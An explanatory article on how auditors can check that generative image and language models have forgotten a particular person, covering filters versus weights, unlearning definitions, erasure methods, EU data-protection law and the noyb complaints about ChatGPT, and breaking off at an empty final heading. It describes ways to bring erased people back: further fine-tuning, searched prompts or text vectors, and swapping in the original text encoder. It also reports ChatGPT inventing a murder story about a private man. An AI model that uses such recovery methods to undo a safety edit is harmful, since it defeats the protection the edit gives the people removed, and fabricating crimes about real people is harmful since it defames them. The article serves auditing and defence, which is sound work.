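# Verifying that a generative model has forgotten a specific person

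## What it means for a model to forget a person

Generative models are programs that produce new text or images after training on very large collections of existing text and images. Those collections contain photographs of real people and writing about them, so a trained model can often draw a named person's face or recite facts about their life. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Concept erasure is the related practice of changing an image model so that it no longer produces a named thing, style or person.

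*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) shows three pictures generated from the prompt "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston". The first, from the openly released image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, shows the actress. The second, generated after the researchers applied an erasure method named MACE (mass concept erasure) to the model, shows a stranger. The researchers then trained the erased model a little further on photographs of randomly chosen celebrities, none of them Aniston, and the same prompt produced a picture of her again.

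Anyone who saw only the second picture would have concluded that the erasure had worked. Here Aniston is the target person, who should no longer be in the model. The provider is the company or developer that trained the model and claims to have removed that person. The auditor is whoever tests that claim, whether the provider's own staff, an outside body, or the target person.

### Weights, filters and run-time material

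A product like ChatGPT is a good deal more than a model, and a person can sit in three different parts of it.

A deployed system has weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model, and a layer of filters that check what goes in and what comes out. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever certain names came up. 404 Media tried "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley" and got an error each time. A press report in the AI Incident Database traces the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Willison (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's API still worked normally, so nobody had removed David Mayer from the model itself. Such filters even require the provider to keep some information about the person, because they must recognise the name or face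 they block.

A system can also use information it fetches or receives at run time, such as search results, an uploaded photograph, or notes saved from an earlier conversation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval stores, long-term memories, caches and the state of connected tools among the places where information can survive a change to the weights. A language model whose training data didn't include the target person will still describe her fluently if a web search adds her biography to its prompt. Because that description comes from the search result, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the weights contain information about her.

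A provider's offer to remove personal information may cover only a model's outputs, not its weights. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a person may be able to ask that certain information stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI could meet that commitment with a filter. That may be enough for someone who only wants the chatbot to stop repeating a false story.

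### How an image model turns noise into a face

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and training one starts by spoiling pictures. Software takes a captioned picture x₀ and mixes it with random static n:

xₜ = a·x₀ + b·n, where a² + b² = 1

The mixture is nearly all picture at low values of the step number t and nearly all static at the highest value. A neural network, the noise predictor, takes the mixture, the step number and the caption, and outputs an estimate of n. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true static, averaged over a huge number of pictures and steps. The network learns what Jennifer Aniston looks like through this same training, not in a separate stage, because weights that reflect her face produce better estimates of the static in noisy photographs of her.

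Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure static. The predictor estimates the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and these steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until a picture remains. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation required by working on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

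The prompt gets in through two further components. A text encoder converts it into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers inside the noise predictor then connect those vectors to the image. Each location in the half-finished picture produces a query Q, each piece of the prompt produces a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: the layer scores every piece of the prompt against every location, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and gives each location a blend of the values in those proportions. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the noise predictor in Stable Diffusion has roughly 860 million weights and the text encoder 123 million.

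In Stable Diffusion, the name "Jennifer Aniston" affects the picture only through the keys and values. An engineer can edit the small matrices that compute them so that her name produces the keys and values of a generic woman, leaving the hundreds of millions of other weights unchanged. The name then no longer works, but the edit alone is no reason to think the model has lost the ability to draw her face.

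The last ingredient is guidance, which strengthens the prompt's pull. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, give the usual recipe. At each step the predictor runs twice, once without the prompt (n₀) and once with it (n₁), and the program uses

n₀ + λ(n₁ − n₀)

When λ = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values amplify the prompt's effect. If someone alters the weights so that n₁ equals n₀ for this name, the bracket is zero and the name has no effect at any λ. The model still produces a presentable picture, because n₀ alone is enough to turn random noise into an image.

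Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two newer image models, replace the older network design, the U-Net, with transformers that process text and image pieces together. They also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (which way to move the noisy picture, and how fast) instead of the noise. Maleki and Pourmoazemi show that, in a standard set-up, a simple linear formula converts one kind of prediction into the other, so the description above is still a useful guide. However, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) warns that many erasure methods built for U-Nets cannot be applied directly to the newer designs, so a provider's success on an old model is weak evidence about its current one.

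### How a language model holds a fact

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token on the basis of these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Facts about people show up in a language model only through the probabilities it gives to the next word. After "Jackie Chan was born in", a model trained on enough film journalism gives a high probability to "Hong", and then to "Kong". The model has no entry for Chan that an engineer could look up and delete. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes the information as spread across the parameters, and adds that a named person can also be recovered through aliases, relations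 and descriptions. Removing a person therefore means removing a whole set of facts. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses Chan as its example. The model should stop reproducing all the facts about him, including that he is a martial artist and actor, was born in Hong Kong and starred in *Rush Hour*, however the question is phrased.

A model's output text reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Suppose "Hong" has a probability of 0.9 before unlearning and 0.02 afterwards, when "Beijing" becomes the most likely output. A user who sees "Beijing" would assume the fact is gone. But if a model that had never encountered Chan would give "Hong" a probability of only 0.001, the unlearned model is still twenty times as likely to produce it.

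### Unlearning and the retrained reference

The formal definition compares a model that has been changed to forget something with a model that never had the information. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, divide the training data D into a forget set F, whose influence has to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else in D. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the retrained reference. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the changed model matches this reference.

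The match has to be between distributions, because training involves chance. The order in which examples arrive is random, for one thing, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Exact unlearning means that the procedure produces each possible model with the same probability that retraining would. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance, whether the yardstick is the weights or the behaviour. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. For every set S of possible outcomes,

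Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Exact unlearning does not always require full retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines the results. When a deletion request arrives, only the shard that held the data needs retraining. This works only if the developer built the model this way in the first place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper et al., 2024) notes that existing large models cannot be converted afterwards, and that nearly all the approximate methods backed by proofs come from older kinds of machine learning and do not transfer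 readily to generative models. For the systems people complain about, the retrained reference is therefore mostly an ideal for auditors to compare against, and few providers will ever pay to build it at full scale.

Concept erasure often has no forget set. The provider starts from a name, and someone has to decide what it covers. Yoon and colleagues observe that "forget Stephen King" might refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and they would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified set of data. That would be clearer, because without a reference model nobody can tell how close a result came to success. Still, the people who make these requests want to be removed entirely, and they seldom have a dataset in mind.

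### Deleting the records does not delete the person

Deleting a person's photographs from a provider's storage does not change a model that has already trained on them. Retraining the model without them does, though perhaps less than the person expects. Suppose the forget set contains every picture she uploaded, but the training data still includes her friends' wedding albums, press photographs and a video still from a conference. A model retrained on that data may still generate a good likeness of her, even though the unlearning was exact.

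Widening the forget set creates its own problems. Bogen and colleagues ask whether it should include family photographs, which also show other people, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Text is just as difficult, because a provider that removed every page naming Jackie Chan would also remove much of what its model could learn about Hong Kong cinema.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs with Mickey in them, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. The problem should be smaller for private individuals, who appear in far fewer strangers' photographs than Mickey does, but it is much the same for anyone well known.

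A model can infer some information about a person without any records of her. If the training data covers many people with a similar age, address and background, a user can enter her details and the model may produce a plausible, perhaps even correct, guess about her health. A reference model retrained without her data would do this too, and would occasionally generate a lookalike by chance. Never producing anything that resembles her is the wrong standard for forgetting, because a model that never had data about her could fail it.

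### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that the model still contains the knowledge but no longer outputs it when asked. Removal means that extracting the knowledge from the model is at least as hard as extracting it from a model that never had it.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which erasure might work inside an image model. In the first, the prompt steers generation away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. In the second, erasure destroys the model's ability to draw the concept, so the prompt still steers generation towards where the concept was, but the result is a neighbouring image. Both produce a coherent picture of something else. An unmodified model also produces a coherent picture when given a nonsense prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". An auditor who enters the target person's name should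 expect a clean, unrelated portrait under either account, and so cannot use one to tell which kind of erasure occurred.

Refusals from a language model are just as ambiguous. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model that marks a name as unknown. When they amplified it, the model declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, even though they had deleted nothing. Consistently answering "I don't know" can even be evidence against a claim of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct or sensible answers, so a model that refuses every question on the subject behaves differently from the reference.

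In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) formalize the weakness of ordinary checks. An erasure method typically enforces zero probability of generating an image of the target for each prompt on a limited list. It does not constrain what the model generates from other prompts or after a slight change to its weights. They argue that if small changes to the prompt or weights bring the concept back, it was never really removed.

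One of their tests trains the erased model on a handful of pictures of the missing concept, but with enough such training any capable image model will learn to draw a face it has never seen. A person's return is therefore evidence of suppression only if it comes sooner, or with less help, than it would in a model that had never learned the person. Aniston's return meets this condition more clearly than most, because the photographs in the further training were all of other people and could not have taught the model her face.

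## Stating exactly what is claimed to be gone

Almost no test result can contradict the claim that "the model has forgotten her." If prompting the model with her name produces a stranger's face, the claim looks true. If a friend then uploads a holiday photo of her and gets back a perfect likeness, the provider can say the model merely copied the photo. So before testing, an auditor has to get the provider to commit to a claim that a specific result would prove false.

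A provider could mean any of four things:

- The blocking claim: the product no longer shows outputs about her.
- The influence claim: the model behaves as if her data had never been in the training set.
- The recovery claim: nobody can get knowledge of her out of the weights more easily than out of a model that never had it.
- The incapacity claim: the system cannot depict or describe her at all, whatever a user feeds it.

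If a claim says that a live product blocks answers about a person, one answer about her from that product disproves it. When ChatGPT stopped mid-answer at the name "David Mayer", OpenAI's API still answered normally, so a claim that the name was blocked would have been true of the website but false of "OpenAI's services". A name filter also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name, and it misses questions that describe the person without naming her.

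The influence claim and the recovery claim can each hold without the other. A model retrained without the photographs a woman uploaded meets the influence claim for those photographs, even if it can still draw her because it learned her face from other people's albums. If an engineer instead overwrites what the model stored about her face so thoroughly that no probe can recover it, the model meets the recovery claim, but her photographs may still influence it because they also helped teach it what backlit hair looks like. Most people who ask for removal would probably be happy with the second outcome and furious about the first.

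An influence claim needs a list of the records it covers. A recovery claim needs a limit on effort, because no one can test "never, by any means". A testable recovery claim, with illustrative figures, might read: "In version 3 of the model, as of 1 December 2026, someone who holds the weights and makes 10,000 attempts will not get her face more often than from a comparable model that never trained on her." If a provider won't name a version, a date or an effort limit, the auditor should assume it is claiming only blocking.

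### A face supplied at run time

Some image models can generate a person's face without her name. Arc2Face, a diffusion model for faces, works from a photograph. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A face-recognition network called ArcFace converts the photograph into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. Software pads the list with zeros to 768 numbers, the length the text encoder uses for a piece of a word, and inserts it at the blank in a fixed prompt, roughly "photo of a [blank] person". The text encoder and noise predictor then run as usual, producing a new portrait of the person in the photograph, possibly with a different pose or expression.

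If Arc2Face were retrained without any pictures of a particular person, it could still generate her portrait from an uploaded photo. The recognition network computes an embedding for any face, and the generator would have learned from other people's pictures how to turn embeddings into portraits. The likeness might be slightly worse. Unlearning is meant to reproduce this retrained model, so even after perfect unlearning, anyone with a photo of her could generate her likeness. A provider that cites unlearning as grounds for claiming the model cannot produce her likeness is promising something unlearning is not designed to achieve.

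Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues alter Arc2Face so that her embedding produces another person's face. A retrained model would not behave that way, so their edit is better thought of as a block inside the weights. To make the incapacity claim even roughly true, a provider would have to compare every upload and output with her face and refuse the matches. Like a name filter, this check would need a stored record of her, and it would sometimes turn away people who look like her.

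Text works in much the same way, since anyone who pastes her CV into a chatbot will get a fluent description of her. Notes saved from earlier chats are easier to remove. As Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, they typically sit in ordinary searchable storage, and a provider can find and delete them as it would entries in a customer database. An auditor should ask about those notes separately and test from a fresh account that has none, because an old conversation may otherwise supply the answer.

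### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. It has an exception for processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information. *Article 17 and the public record* (2026), by Notabilias, a consultancy that drafts Wikipedia entries, explains what this means for the encyclopedia. A user can have the Wikimedia Foundation delete her email address and server logs, but requests to take down a public figure's biography, compiled from newspapers and court records, nearly always fail.

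The same article cites the European Court of Justice's 2014 ruling against Google, which let people have a result removed from searches on their own name while the page itself stayed online. That is a blocking remedy, and it closely resembles what OpenAI offers for ChatGPT on its help page.

None of this settles whether a trained model's weights contain personal data. Two European authorities gave opposite answers in 2024.

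*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that language models store no personal data. Its example is the name "Mia Müller", which a typical model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens refers to her, and the weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. On this view, a person can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but has no such right against the model itself. If Hamburg is right, the law requires nothing of a provider beyond the blocking claim.

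The argument from fragments is weak, because a paper file on Mia Müller also consists of individual letters of the alphabet that refer to nobody. The test is whether the arrangement of the fragments reveals a fact about a particular person, and a model that reliably continues "Jackie Chan was born in" with "Hong Kong" reveals such a fact.

Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. Under the Court's case law, data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction takes expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to tell a memorised sentence from an invented one. Deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. The paper also notes that a model's output can match training text by coincidence, which is a good reason to test the same questions on a model that was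 never trained on data about her.

Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, disagreed. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of somebody extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant for every person whose data went into it, and so is the likelihood of somebody obtaining that data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or anyone else, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available. An output filter can make queries less likely to reveal personal data but may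 do nothing to prevent direct extraction.

The Opinion is about whether a whole model is anonymous, so applying it to the erasure of one person is a slight stretch, but it fits surprisingly well. Its standard is close to the recovery claim, with "reasonably likely" as the limit on effort. It is stricter in one respect, because it has no negative control. Read literally, the standard is that no output should relate to the people in the training data, so a lucky guess about her would count against the model even if a model that had never seen her would guess the same.

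The Board also puts the burden of proof on the provider. If a regulator cannot confirm from the provider's documents that the measures worked, it may find that the provider has breached its duty of accountability. Successful tests count only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tried.

VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a position between the two authorities, arguing that the prompt is the means of identification and that whether anyone is likely to use it depends on the application. This is useful to an auditor because a recruitment chatbot routinely receives applicants' names, while a coding assistant rarely does.

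The Opinion was still in use in late 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) in September. Its glossary lists the Opinion simply as the "AI Opinion".

However, the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which includes a rule for sensitive categories of data such as health records. The draft, reprinted in a paper from the dentists' association CED (2026), would require a developer who finds such data in a training set or a model to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. Providers of today's large models would presumably often argue that removal takes disproportionate effort.

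The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, describes a fallback that applies where removal is technically impossible, which would be a narrower exception if the final text included it. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, so none of this is law yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would also keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which would leave the disagreement between Hamburg and the Board unresolved.

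### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb has tested these rules on ChatGPT twice. Fortune (2024) reported the first complaint, made to Austria's regulator in April 2024 over a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, so it was candid about making only the blocking claim.

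The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. In its complaint to Norway's regulator, noyb (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. All of that was false, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produced accurate results about him.

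Neither the influence claim nor the recovery claim would give Holmen what he needs. The murder story may not have appeared in any training document, so there may be nothing to put in a forget set. A model retrained without any pages about him might still invent something just as bad when asked about an unfamiliar Norwegian name. He wants the product to stop telling the story, so a reliable block would be a remedy for him.

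ChatGPT stopped repeating the false information after OpenAI added web search, but noyb maintained that the information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). Nobody can check that from the new answers, because search results now shape them.

The Decoder could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or in four rival chatbots. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory function had been off and that other accounts had produced the same reply, but it had not shared evidence of this. Even if the screenshot is genuine, it shows little about how often the model produced the story. An auditor would want to ask the same question many times and record the model version and settings.

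### Public figures and private individuals

A public figure who asks for removal faces the free-expression exception. So much material about her exists that the provider would also struggle even to list the records for an influence claim. Testing for her is easy, though, because hundreds of known facts can serve as questions and many photographs are available to compare with a generated face.

A private individual has a stronger legal case than a public figure, but her removal is harder to test. The model may never have learned anything about her, in which case finding no trace of her afterward is not evidence of removal. The auditor therefore needs results from before the change, or at least from an earlier version of the model. She will have to supply the photographs and facts for the test herself, and if the auditor enters them into the provider's live service, the provider receives more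 of her data than the model ever held. She may also be in more danger from a stranger with one snapshot of her and a tool like Arc2Face than from anything in a large model's weights.

People can also move from one group to the other. Holmen's complaint led newspapers around the world to print his name alongside the word "murderer". A model trained on that coverage could accurately link the two when describing the chatbot's mistake. A claim that a model has forgotten him therefore has to state which model it covers and when that model's training data end.

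### What each level of access can test

An auditor may have any of four kinds of access. With answers only, which papers call black-box access, she sends inputs and reads the answers. With logits, she also sees a language model's raw scores for the next token. With the weights, or white-box access, she can inspect the model, alter it and train it further. With training records, she has lists of what went into training and what came out of it, along with logs and saved earlier versions.

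| Access | Blocking | Influence | Recovery | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Tests it directly | Weak hints | Can refute it, cannot establish it | Can refute it |
| Logits | Adds little | Useful if a reference model exists | Reveals knowledge that answers hide | Adds little |
| Weights | Cannot test it | Useful if a reference model exists | Gives the most thorough test | Can refute it for the model alone |
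| Training records | Cannot test it | Show what the claim covers | Show what there was to recover | Cannot test it |

More access is not always better. An auditor cannot check blocking from the weights because the filter is separate software, so even with her own copy of the model she still has to test the live product. Records show which pictures the provider says it deleted, and perhaps that it overlooked duplicates, but on their own they do not show what the model can still generate. Image services have no real equivalent of logits, since the noise predictor's estimates normally come only with the weights.

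How much access auditors should insist on depends on who else can reach the model. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may demand different levels of testing for a model open to the public and one that only employees can reach. If anyone can download the weights, a test that only examines answers leaves out most of what an outsider could do. Even for a closed service, whose users see only answers, the Board's test also covers the means available to the provider itself and to third parties who gain access by accident, for example through a leak. Auditors who see only answers can properly check a provider's claim to block output about her, but the provider cannot expect them to confirm that she is gone from the weights.

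## How a person is removed from an image model

An auditor who is told that a provider has removed a person from an image model should first ask for a list of what the provider changed, because traces of the person can remain in anything it didn't change.

### Cutting the link between a name and a face

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the target person's name and no photographs. It uses two copies of the model. The copy under training draws half-finished pictures from her name. For each one, a frozen copy makes two noise predictions, n₀ without a prompt and n₁ with her name. Training then moves the edited copy's prediction for her name towards

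n₀ − η(n₁ − n₀)

where η sets the strength. With η = 0, her name would simply stop having an effect. The usual setting is η = 1, which goes further: her name now steers the picture away from her face as strongly as it used to steer towards it. Guidance multiplies this. Provided the edit hasn't moved n₀ itself, putting the new prediction into the guidance formula gives n₀ − λη(n₁ − n₀), and λ is commonly 7.5.

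A model never trained on images of her would instead treat her name as that of an unfamiliar woman and draw somebody, with no tendency to avoid one particular face. So ESD does not aim for the retrained reference, and its training target depends on how the frozen model already represents her looks.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and ESD-u changes the other layers. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some of his style from images generated in the styles of other painters, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. ESD-x is therefore the natural choice for a named person, but it leaves everything outside cross-attention unchanged. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" (2023) claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it trains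 only on the name.

If a provider reports using "ESD-u", it is still unclear which weights it changed, because papers describe the method differently. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) says ESD-u changes all the parameters. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) say it changes only cross-attention, which looks like a mistake. An auditor with access to the weights from before and after erasure can subtract one set from the other to see which ones changed.

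*Unified Concept Editing* introduced a method, UCE, that edits the matrices behind the keys and values directly, with no training run. Write W for one of these matrices and c for the text vector of her name. UCE looks for a new W that gives c the output of a substitute c*, such as "a woman", and leaves the output for a list of other prompts p alone:

minimise Σ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

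This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly, and the edit takes less than a minute. For a single name, the formula amounts to adding

(W_old c* − W_old c) · cᵀ(ccᵀ + P)⁻¹

to the old matrix, where P is the sum of ppᵀ over the preserved prompts. The first factor is the move from her to the substitute. The second factor turns any other text vector into a single number, roughly its overlap with her name after allowing for the preserved prompts. Every other name therefore shifts along the same line, by an amount that depends on the overlap. If the target is Jennifer Aniston, "Jennifer Lawrence" might move noticeably and "tractor" hardly at all.

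These small shifts add up. The researchers could erase about 100 artists before general picture quality fell sharply. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500.

MACE, the method that seemed to remove Aniston in the opening example, also deals with the words around the name. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *MACE* that the text encoder mixes information between words, so traces of a name end up in the words around it. They took a prompt for a puppy, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and still got an image of a puppy.

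MACE begins with a closed-form edit much like UCE's, but applies it to the words around the name, so that they produce the keys and values they would have had next to a generic term. For each name, it then trains a LoRA module (low-rank adaptation, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to W) on eight pictures of the person generated by the model itself. The module learns to weaken the connection between the name and the part of the picture that shows the person. A final formula merges the modules for up to 100 names.

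MACE concentrated this training on the later, less noisy steps of generation. In the early steps, portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are the same vague outline of a face, so a change there could affect every famous person named Paul.

ESD-x, UCE and MACE all leave the text encoder and the great majority of the noise predictor unchanged. In principle, the model can still generate the person's face from any input that evokes it without using the altered link, such as a detailed description or a text vector that corresponds to no real word.

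### How the older methods stand today

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, compared these methods with their own, OCE, which rotates W instead of adding to it. They erased 10 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in one run and 100 in another, and counted how often an automatic celebrity detector still recognised the person named in the prompt.

| Method | Erased people recognised (10 erased) | Other celebrities recognised (10 erased) | Erased people recognised (100 erased) | Other celebrities recognised (100 erased) |
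|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| ESD | 10% | 35% | 19% | 24% |
| UCE | 2% | 91% | 59% | 77% |
| MACE | 2% | 97% | 8% | 92% |
| OCE | 1% | 97% | 3% | 94% |

UCE works well for ten names but poorly for a hundred, as expected from its formula. ESD removes most of the targets, but also most of the other celebrities. MACE still works well with 100 people, though it took half an hour to remove them, compared with about four seconds for OCE. The tests used ordinary prompts containing the person's name, so the table provides little evidence about what remains in the weights.

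The three older methods, ESD, UCE and MACE, now serve mainly as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x and UCE as baselines for removal requests that arrive one after another, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes ESD in a comparison on flow-matching models. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE cannot be used on autoregressive image models, which generate a picture one piece at a time.

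FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues edited certain of its embedding layers instead. A provider that says it "used UCE" on a recent model has therefore named a formula but not the layers it edited.

### Training against attempts to bring the person back

As part of the removal, a provider can also search for ways around its edit and train the model to resist them. This search uses probes, which are tests that try to make the model generate the target person again.

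*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which builds on ESD. The method searches for a prompt that makes the current model produce the erased concept, adjusts the weights so that the prompt no longer produces it, and repeats. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour on a list of other concepts close to the original.

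*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn resists probes best when it changes the text encoder. This complicates an audit because the noise predictor, which produces the image, stays unchanged. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is public, so anyone who holds the model's weights could in principle put the original encoder back.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue in *STEREO* that repeatedly patching one model degrades its ordinary images and still misses some weak points. STEREO therefore searches for weak points before making the final repair. It alternates between erasing the concept and finding a text vector that brings it back, and collects the successful vectors. It then discards the edited model and returns to the original, using a single round of training to push its predictions away from all the collected vectors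 and towards an anchor, a harmless concept that replaces the target.

The STEREO paper reports tests on nudity, objects and artistic styles, but not on faces. A person's face is much more similar to other faces than nudity is to other concepts, so a provider that cites STEREO for removing a person needs its own test results on faces.

This kind of robustness reduces image quality. When Sun and colleagues compared methods for erasing nudity, the FID on everyday prompts (lower is better) was about 39 for UCE, 47 for STEREO and 57 for AdvUnlearn. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO's robustness reduced image quality. The SuMa method is designed to limit this loss by moving the target only as far as a close but distinct neighbour, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. Its experiments include celebrities.

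Training against probes closes the routes to the person's likeness that the provider's search found, but it may leave others open. If the auditor tests the model with the same kind of search, the result will probably look better than it should. The auditor should ask which probes the provider used and add some that it didn't.

### Removing a face that has no name

Some face generators take no text, so a person can't be removed by unlinking their name from their face. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE, which removes a person from such a generator using a single photograph. The generator is a GAN (generative adversarial network), which produces a face in one pass from an array of numbers called a latent code. A separate encoder finds the code for a given photo. GUIDE retrains the generator so that the target person's code, and codes close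 to it, produce something near the average face.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *SUGAR* that the average face itself reveals the erasure. If every erased person comes out looking alike, a stranger who uploads a photo of one of them and gets that face back can guess that the person was deliberately removed.

SUGAR instead trains a small network to choose a substitute for each person. The substitute has a similar overall structure but a different identity according to a face-recognition system. SUGAR then retrains the generator to draw the substitute when given the person's code or slightly altered versions of it, which also covers other photos of that person. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for faces close to that person's.

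The researchers used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after removal. The network computes an identity similarity score, which is near 0 for unrelated people and near 1 for a perfect match. The score should be low for people the generator is meant to forget and high for those it is meant to keep, who were drawn here from its training photos.

| | SUGAR, 1 removed | GUIDE, 1 removed | SUGAR, 50 removed | GUIDE, 50 removed |
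|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity similarity, people to forget | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Identity similarity, people to keep | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| FID, people to keep | 95 | 112 | 164 | 198 |

GUIDE removes people more thoroughly than SUGAR, but after 50 removals the model has also lost nearly everyone else. SUGAR preserves other people much better but still does considerable damage. After 50 removals, a person who should have been kept has a similarity score of 0.36, the same as the target's score after a single removal. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different photo collections, but it shows why an auditor needs a control to interpret a similarity score.

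Nguyen and colleagues also asked 60 people to match each face to the one picture out of five that showed the same person. The 579 answers covered 20 people to forget and 20 to keep. For the forgotten people, 80 to 100% of participants failed to find the match with either method. For the people to keep, participants were right 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. The 1.9% is oddly low, since guessing would give about 20%. Participants may have been able to decline to choose, or GUIDE's distorted faces may have led them to the wrong picture. The 86% is more useful because it shows that people can still recognise faces that score poorly on the automatic measure.

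In some of these experiments, the people to "forget" came from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photos that the generator had not trained on, so there was no memory of them to remove. The encoder can find a code for almost any face, and the edit blocks the codes around the one for the person being forgotten. GUIDE and SUGAR do not change the encoder, and in principle the generator can still draw that person from a code outside the blocked area.

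### PIU, step by step

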